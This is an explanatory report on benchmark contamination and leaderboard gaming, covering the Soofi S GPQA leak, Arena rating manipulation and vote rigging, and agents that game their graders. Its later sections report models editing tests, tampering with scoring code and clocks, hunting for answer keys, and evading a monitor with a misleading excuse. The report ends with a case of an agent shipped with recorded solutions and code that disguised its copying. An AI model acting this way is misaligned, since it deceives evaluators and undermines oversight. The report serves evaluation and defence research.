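A survey called *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that word matching and Min-K% Prob both become less reliable when test questions are paraphrased. It also notes that passing such a check doesn't guarantee that later models will be clean, because the next collection of web pages may contain the test. Dekoninck and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can deliberately evade detectors. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that several detectors perform close to chance on reasoning models.

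### The reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, together with much of its training data. Members of the public found reworded GPQA questions in the data, in English and in machine-translated German, including some from GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset. The developers confirmed this in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

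The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to hold reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. The program that built it selected any split labelled "train". GPQA has no practice questions. Its only split is the test itself, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. According to Droste and colleagues, the program therefore took the whole test. In a wider check, they found that the same mistake had affected three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

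The team had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in the later stage of training. During that stage, the score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers out of 198. The model also gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so the rise on GPQA looked normal. Some of it may have been genuine improvement. The report does not estimate how many points came from the leaked questions, and finding out would probably require retraining the model without them.

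Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from all their tables and charts and recalculated the average scores without it for every model they compared. They also withdrew a group of tests that had included GPQA, and released a corrected version of QA-base. They say the model's relative rankings didn't change. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Ellamind confirmed the model's results with private test questions. Ellamind is a company in the consortium, so this is not an independent check.

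The Decoder covered the release on 13 July and the corrected report on 24 July, less than two weeks later. Members of the consortium see this as evidence that openness works. The case supports them, since the leak was visible in the data but not in the scores. It also fits the conclusion of Zarzecki and colleagues that open records of training data are the most reliable basis for claiming that a test is uncontaminated. But openness also puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a company that had made the same mistake with secret data could still be advertising its GPQA score.

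GPQA Diamond was already becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. By September 2026 the best ones scored about 95%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company no longer runs it on new releases. The benchmark could still distinguish between smaller open models such as Soofi S, so a leak that added a few points mattered.

To prevent a repeat, Soofi's developers now check each dataset against a list of splits that its original publication describes as suitable for training. They also search the final training data for runs of words from their tests. That search would probably have missed many of the reworded GPQA questions, so the list is the main protection against this mistake.

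## Leaderboards built on human votes and model judges, 2023 to 2026

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. One attraction of the site was that a question nobody has asked yet can't leak into training data.

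The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By 2025 it was the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), so developers had good reason to look for ways to raise their models' rankings.

### From votes to a ranking

Simply counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

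P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site looks for the strengths that best explain all the votes it has collected, then converts them to ratings R on a more convenient scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its battles, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

The method can also compare models that have never been in the same battle. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 3 times as strong as C, so A is 4.5 times as strong as C and should beat it 82% of the time. This assumes that voters ask for similar things in every battle.

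### Long answers and bold headings

Voters can't always tell which answer is correct, but they can easily see which one is longer and better laid out, so a developer can win votes by training a model to write long answers full of headings and lists. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, responded at the end of August with a correction called style control.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation then estimates how much voters reward each feature, at the same time as it estimates the models' strengths. For length, the feature is based on

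z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give z = 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02, because few readers would notice a 20-token difference between answers that long.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers three times as long, so z is 0.5. If voters reward length by 100 points per unit of z, the wordier model leads by 50 points and wins 57% of the battles. Style control attributes those 50 points to length and gives both models the same rating. It can separate the effect of length from that of quality because answer lengths vary between battles.

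With the style control correction, a form of devaluation, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than the other style features.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that length can accompany quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning step by step. Style control may then take away points that a model deserved. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. In 2025 LMArena noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, and tested a version that also counted emojis and rated the tone of each answer (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

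Arena has since used the same technique against unintended biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature for each bias to the calculation.

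### The best of ten equal variants

A developer can also gain from luck. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and a developer can test several variants and publish only the one that scores best.

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants and each takes part in 1,000 evenly matched battles. Luck typically moves a win rate by about 1.6 percentage points (0.5 / √1,000), which is worth about 11 rating points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected gain is

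1.54 × 11 ≈ 17 points

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. A 17-point lead means winning only 52.4% of battles, but many models have nearly the same score, and four others ranked between the two copies.

Selection can also put the weaker developer ahead. If a rival's only entry is truly 10 points better than the ten variants, the highest-scoring of the ten will still finish 7 points ahead of it on average.

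In practice the variants differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If quality and luck vary equally among a developer's variants, about half of the winner's lead comes from quality.

The Ladder limited this kind of gain in machine learning contests by hiding small improvements from contestants, but Arena privately gives developers each variant's results.

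### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. They began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counts private variants using Chatbot Arena battles from January to March 2025, in which the unnamed models were asked who had made them. It attributes 27 to Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. It reports another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because a model can give the wrong answer about its maker. The choice of period may also make Meta look unusual, since other companies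 had fewer releases to prepare for.

Developers also get data from the site. A company that runs its own model sees every question the model receives, so the more often its models appear, the more it learns about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models combined. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from Reka, a small startup, appeared in more than 3.3%.

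This data is valuable partly because some questions are repeated. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues' models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The researchers also trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. For each question, GPT-4o chose between the version's answer and one from Llama-3.1-8B.

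| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The training had improved the model's answers to the kind of question Arena users ask, with no sign of broader improvement.

The last complaint was about models that the site had stopped using in battles. The site officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. This can distort the ranking when users' questions change. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired early keeps a score based mostly on other languages. In a simulation with four models, the order of all four changed when one was retired just before the questions changed.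 The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) recommended that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every variant tested and limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. It also recommended that the site treat open and commercial models equally when retiring them, select models for battles more fairly, and publish a full list of retired models.

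### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the paper's findings. It says the paper understates open models' share of battles, which LMArena puts at 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about labels. The paper's 8.9% covers only models it classes as fully open source, and it gives another 29.7% for models with only their weights released. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

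LMArena disputes the claim that testing variants privately and selecting the best can add 100 points. The figure came from a simulation, and LMArena says its size depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

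The earlier calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes, luck typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should gain about 14. LMArena is also right that this gain shrinks as votes accumulate. A variant that gained 17 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes would keep about 8 of them after another 1,000, and less than 2 after 9,000 more. But companies announce their rank on the day of release, before most of those votes are cast.

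LMArena also points out that the error margins of the two identical Aya models overlap, so their scores are not meaningfully different. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores gains from random differences between them.

In its reply, LMArena denies that large companies get special treatment. It says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. In March 2024, LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in the reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by university labs.

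LMArena objects that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with Arena's. But that agreement was measured across ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label its model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

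### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case had come to light a few weeks earlier. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on the leaderboard. The model that had earned this rank, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one people could download. Meta's announcement described the ranked model as an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this.

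The site's operators then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. Surge AI describes answers full of emojis, bold text and bullet points, even in reply to a request for the time. The company also checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells data from its own human raters, so it has an interest in making public votes look unreliable.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Luck in choosing among similar variants can move a model by a few places, but is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places.

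Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the ranking was misleading because customers got a different model. The case is similar to that of the Android phones that ran faster during benchmarks.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been fudged a little and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

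LMArena said it was changing its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". It did not ban Meta, whose later models appear on the leaderboard.

### False votes

Anyone who can recognise a model from its answers can vote for it whenever it appears. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple classifier could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks using old voting records rather than the live leaderboard.

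| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker starts far more battles than it votes in because the chosen model rarely appears. Low-ranked models are easier to move, partly because they have fewer genuine votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in battles between other models. The Bradley-Terry calculation fits all the ratings together, so a vote that harms a close rival can help the chosen model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 false votes cast this way raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 from voting only for the model itself. These results assumed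 the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a smaller and more realistic test with 25 models, the attacks that used every battle raised the model by 3 to 5 places on average.

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators, who already had bot protection and limits on how often people could vote, and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In January 2025 the operators knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking, though a careful one might have gone unnoticed.

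These measures work mainly by raising the price. With N actions, a limit of m per account, and costs of a for each account and c for each action, an attack costs about

(N / m) × a + N × c + the cost of the classifier

Without any defences, the attacker pays only for the classifier, which Huang and colleagues estimated would cost $440. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, a rate limit lowers the number of votes each account can cast, and a CAPTCHA raises the cost of each vote. Rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 per vote because the attacker would have to prepare new ones, so the 45,000 votes needed to move a model from second to first would cost about $99,000. Rejecting repeated questions would not stop developers who can recognise their own model by a hidden mark in its text.

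Both teams also tested ways to find false votes after people had cast them.

| Defence | Effect in simulations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Attackers can vary their votes |
| Compare each user's votes with those of normal users | Caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their model | Detection fell to 20% for one attack once it included some normal votes |
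| Publish slightly altered ratings, so that attackers copy the wrong pattern | Caught more of the attackers who imitated normal users | Larger alterations make the public ranking less accurate |
| Discard results that past ratings make unlikely | Cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7 | Also discards genuine upsets |

The last defence can seriously harm honest entrants. If a model is expected to lose 75% of its battles against a stronger one, the strictest version of the filter discards the 25% it wins, so those wins can't correct the ranking if the weaker model has been underrated. As with fake-review filters, someone who spreads activity over enough accounts can pass for many ordinary users, but has to pay for every account.

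### A constant answer that beat the judge

Some benchmarks replace human voters with a language model. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark adjusts its win rate for answer length, much as style control does.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives every instruction the same irrelevant answer, written only to mislead the judge. The model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with model judges.

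Zheng and colleagues wrote the answer without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped them. An organiser could easily catch this entry by checking whether it gives the same answer to different questions. But the researchers warn that a language model could write misleading answers that are harder to notice, and they call for anti-cheating measures in such benchmarks. It is unclear whether AlpacaEval changed its judge in response. The organisers of any benchmark with a model judge could test a null model of their own before launch, since a high score would show that the judge can't be trusted.

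Arena now uses model judges too. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks agents partly by how they behave during real tasks. It first counted failed commands with fixed rules, which wrongly flagged correct tests and searches that found nothing. In October Arena replaced the rules with a language model that considers what each command was for. This should reduce accidental errors, but the judge now reads text that the agent being tested has influenced.

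### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's rules now address the Maverick problem. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in October 2026, lets a company release a model early on Arena and receive a preliminary score, but the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. It must also make the model available elsewhere within two weeks. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena has retested it. Arena also removes a model if its maker withdraws access within 30 days.

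A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on Arena's leaderboard. If a company tested it anonymously before release, the score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than LMArena's 2025 promise, which covered only companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, but the rules no longer specify how many new votes are enough. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, its maker can't stop the test or suppress the score.

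The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the maker of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's question. A company could have used this prompt to make answers more appealing to voters without changing the model. The October version no longer mentions the option to choose a prompt.

Arena has met the request for a public list of retired models. It says that it usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in battles, with some adjustments, and that it corrects the ratings for any differences. It still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Companies can still test several private variants, withdraw any of them and publish only the best. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and don't require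 companies to publish the other scores.

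## Agents that exploit the scoring program, 2025 to spring 2026

Arena's voters and judges see only what a model writes. An agent with a command line can also open files, install software and run programs on the machine where it is tested. If that machine holds the grader or the answers, the agent may be able to copy an answer, interfere with the grader, or write code that passes the grader's checks without doing the task.

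Benchmark designers usually have good reasons for giving agents this much access. A programmer who can't run tests, for example, will struggle to check a fix.

Training can teach agents to misuse the access. Developers often train agents on tasks that a program scores, and a trick that raises the score earns the same reward as an honest solution. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that gaming the score successfully during training makes later versions of a model more likely to do it again.

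### METR's study of reward hacking

In June 2025 METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes leading models gaming its tests without being asked to. Some replaced parts of the grader while it was running. Others searched the running program for information they were not meant to see. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, one trick was to tamper with the clock the scoring program relied on.

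According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of runs. But the rate depended heavily on the task. It reached 100% on certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). An average of 30% could come from an agent that games three tasks in ten every time and never games the others.

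An agent that can read the scoring function can see what the function checks and what it overlooks. Hiding the function would make gaming harder, but some agents, such as those asked to make a program faster, need a way to measure their progress. The tasks with visible scoring may also differ from the others in difficulty, so the 100% rate doesn't show how much visibility alone contributed.

METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero reproduces the results:

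| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only the kind of solution that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these instructions came close to stopping the behaviour, and the smaller differences between them may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per instruction. If so, the fall from 80% to 70% is a difference of only two runs.

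*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate test with four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. Of the five models tested, o3 gamed the scenarios most, often after being told not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a single prompt, judged whether the models had gamed the scenarios, so this evidence is weaker than METR's, but it supports the same conclusion.

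### Tasks that an honest agent can't pass

On an ordinary benchmark, someone has to read an agent's trajectory to find out whether a pass was honest or gamed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so a pass almost always means that the agent gamed the test.

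The researchers started with 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and with the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, the model changed the expected result of a single test. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result.

A badly altered test might still accept a correct repair. To catch such mistakes, the researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the original human repair and on one that changed nothing. If either passed, they removed the task. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and the final set had 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

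Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests they had failed. The instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks that a model passed its cheating rate. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rates were:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
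| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5's cheating rate dropped to 54% on the conflicting version, while o3's rose to 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles (2.9%). Part of this gap may come from the scaffold, since the models had no tools in the main LiveCodeBench runs and most of them cheated more when given tools.

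The models also cheated in different ways. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and instead wrote special code for the tested cases, made comparisons succeed whatever the values were, or made a function return different results for the same input.

A high cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model was trying to deceive anyone. An appendix to the conference submission of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired the software correctly and then noticed that one test was wrong. Its instructions were to stop at that point, but it reversed the test and disclosed the change in its final summary.

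We also can't infer from these rates how much of a model's ordinary score comes from gaming. On the benchmark's impossible tasks, an agent can only fail or game the test, whereas on ordinary tasks it can also pass honestly.

The evidence on whether gaming increases with ability is mixed. Stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Rogero also cites SpecBench, where more capable models did less reward hacking. Results on task difficulty conflict too. On ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks that had been easy in their original form. But according to Rogero, a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman found that some models that behave well on standard tasks start gaming harder versions.

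### Stricter instructions, hidden tests and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues had more success than METR in reducing cheating with instructions. With the loosest prompt, which told the model to pass all the tests without modifying them, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles. The strictest prompt told the model to look for flawed tests, to stop if it found one, and not to tailor its code to pass. This cut GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. But on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

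The researchers tested other measures on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Measure | Effect on cheating | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Almost eliminated successful cheating | Agents did worse on the original tasks |
| Let agents read the tests but not change them | Worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Other tricks still worked |
| Let agents stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
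| Allow one submission instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Average pass rate on the original tasks fell from 83% to 80% |

A few agents passed even when the tests were hidden. Most of them seem to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests, so these passes may not have been gaming.

Letting an agent stop probably helps because an agent that can't stop has to keep submitting after its honest attempts have failed. The option suits an evaluator who wants an accurate measurement, but is less attractive to a company competing for a leaderboard place, because an agent that stops gets no marks for the task, while one that games it undetected gets full marks.

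ImpossibleBench can also test monitors, since nearly every pass is a known case of gaming. Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4 to monitor 193 passing trajectories from LiveCodeBench and 2,371 from SWE-bench. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In one case that the monitor missed, the agent was told to replace some outdated names for database settings. It first did this correctly, but after the altered test failed, it changed the code to prefer the outdated names and explained that this kept the software compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the change did the opposite of what the task asked. It is unclear whether the agent invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

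### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI looked for gaming in ordinary tests it had already run. Hamin and Edelman count any solution that undermines the measurement as cheating. They divide the cases into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark written after the model's training ended. In December 2025 the centre published the share of its logs in which an agent had succeeded this way or through grader gaming:

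| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

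Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each with a secret string to find. Past competitors have published solutions to many of them. GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. CAISI also found that a configuration file accessible to the agents contained one of the secret strings by accident.

The percentages combine results from several models, so they are lower than the rates for the individual models that gamed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini. They make up 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's, and a difference of one percentage point can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

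In CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a particular known security flaw. On some tasks, the agent proves its success by making the server stop responding. In one run, GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server by sending it endless random data. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault more than any one model. A later version of CVE-Bench closes some of these loopholes.

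CAISI's search tool may have missed some cases, so the figures are lower bounds. If the tool caught only half of the gaming on SWE-bench Verified, about the share that the weaker monitor caught on ImpossibleBench, the true rate would be about 0.6% instead of 0.3%, which is still low. Attempts were more common, with all 14 models in the Cybench logs trying at least once to guess a secret string without solving the puzzle, but none succeeded.

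CAISI's logs came from models released by 2025, and later models have sometimes tried much harder to cheat. Rogero reports that in early 2026 METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt reward hacking in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. In March 2026 Anthropic described runs in which the same model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and then looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. In June METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

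### Eight kinds of flaw

Organisers can also look for loopholes before an agent uses them. A 2025 audit described by ddkang checked ten agent benchmarks against 43 requirements and found severe problems in eight. On τ-bench, which tests customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The grader compares text and database contents, so an agent can sometimes match the expected result without taking any action.

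Checking benchmarks by hand takes a long time, and new ones appear every month. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues presented BenchJack, a program that does the work with a coding agent. They first reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a machine or a running program |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
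| Running untrusted input | The grader executes something that the agent supplied |
| Open to judge manipulation | A model judge may treat the agent's answer as instructions |
| Weak matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the expected words |
| Gaps in the logic | The grader skips a check or gives a pass by default |
| Trusting altered results | The grader relies on results that the agent could have changed |
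| Excess permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's agents gained nothing by editing the test files because the harness restores them before grading. But the harness doesn't remove every new file an agent has added, and it runs the tests in the same environment as the agent's work. An added file can therefore make failed tests appear to have passed, and the harness accepts the reported results.

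BenchJack first maps how the benchmark produces a score and where the agent's output enters the process. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw, partly with standard tools that scan code for security problems. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it to see how many tasks pass. The exploit must use the benchmark's official starting point and a normal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during the test. It can't alter the grader beforehand or supply the agent with stored answers, because that would be cheating by the developer.

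Wang and colleagues ran it on ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and it reported 219 flaws. On nine of the benchmarks, it got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of several kinds of test, where the exploit worked on every task in one part.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to game, because most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Poor isolation was among the less common flaws, but it could expose every task, while many errors in the scoring logic affected only individual tasks.

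An exploit's score is also only a lower bound on how high a score gaming can reach on a benchmark. In April 2026 Buntz reported that an exploit agent had scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, in an earlier audit by the same group. In the paper published the next month, OSWorld was among the nine benchmarks with near-perfect scores.

### Repairing a benchmark and attacking it again

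Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

The researchers attribute this to how the benchmarks were designed. A repair can block one way of altering a grader, but an agent that shares the grader's environment can look for another. Organisers have to move the grader out of the agent's reach to prevent this. The four benchmarks where repairs worked well already had features such as strong isolation and fixed scoring rules.

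The researchers repeated the attack and repair for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The results are promising, but the researchers chose these four benchmarks because the first repair had worked well on them, so repairs would probably work less well on others. A result of zero means BenchJack found no further exploit. Both the attacker and the repairer used Anthropic's Claude Code, and a different attacker might find exploits that both missed. Repairs can also make a grader too strict, so organisers should check that it still accepts known correct solutions.

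Wang and colleagues also turned their findings into a list of 30 questions for benchmark designers, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's environment and whether the agent can read the reference answers. In the list, they recommend testing every task with an agent that submits nothing, which would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's airline tasks.

A working exploit doesn't show that anyone on a leaderboard has used it. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could make nearly every task pass without solving it, yet CAISI confirmed gaming in only seven of its 2,490 runs. An agent that used such an exploit on every task would get an implausible score of almost 100%. But a careful developer could use it only on the hardest tasks, as the winners of the pet-adoption contest used only some of the stolen answers. The score would then look normal, and someone would have to read the trajectories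 to find the gaming, as with the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from leftover repository history.

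## Audits of submitted runs and leaderboard sanctions, 2026

On 7 March 2026 a new version of OpenBlock's agent OB-1 appeared on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, and by 13 March it was in first place. That day a rival developer, Monk Z (2026), reported in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* that OB-1's software package contained recordings of 48 successful runs, each on a different task from the benchmark. OB-1's instructions were to read the matching recording when it started one of these tasks and use it as a guide.

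The package also contained code to disguise what the agent was doing. An agent that copies a solution finishes much too quickly, so the code made OB-1 wait until its run time looked normal, and a check for suspiciously fast runs would have missed the copying.

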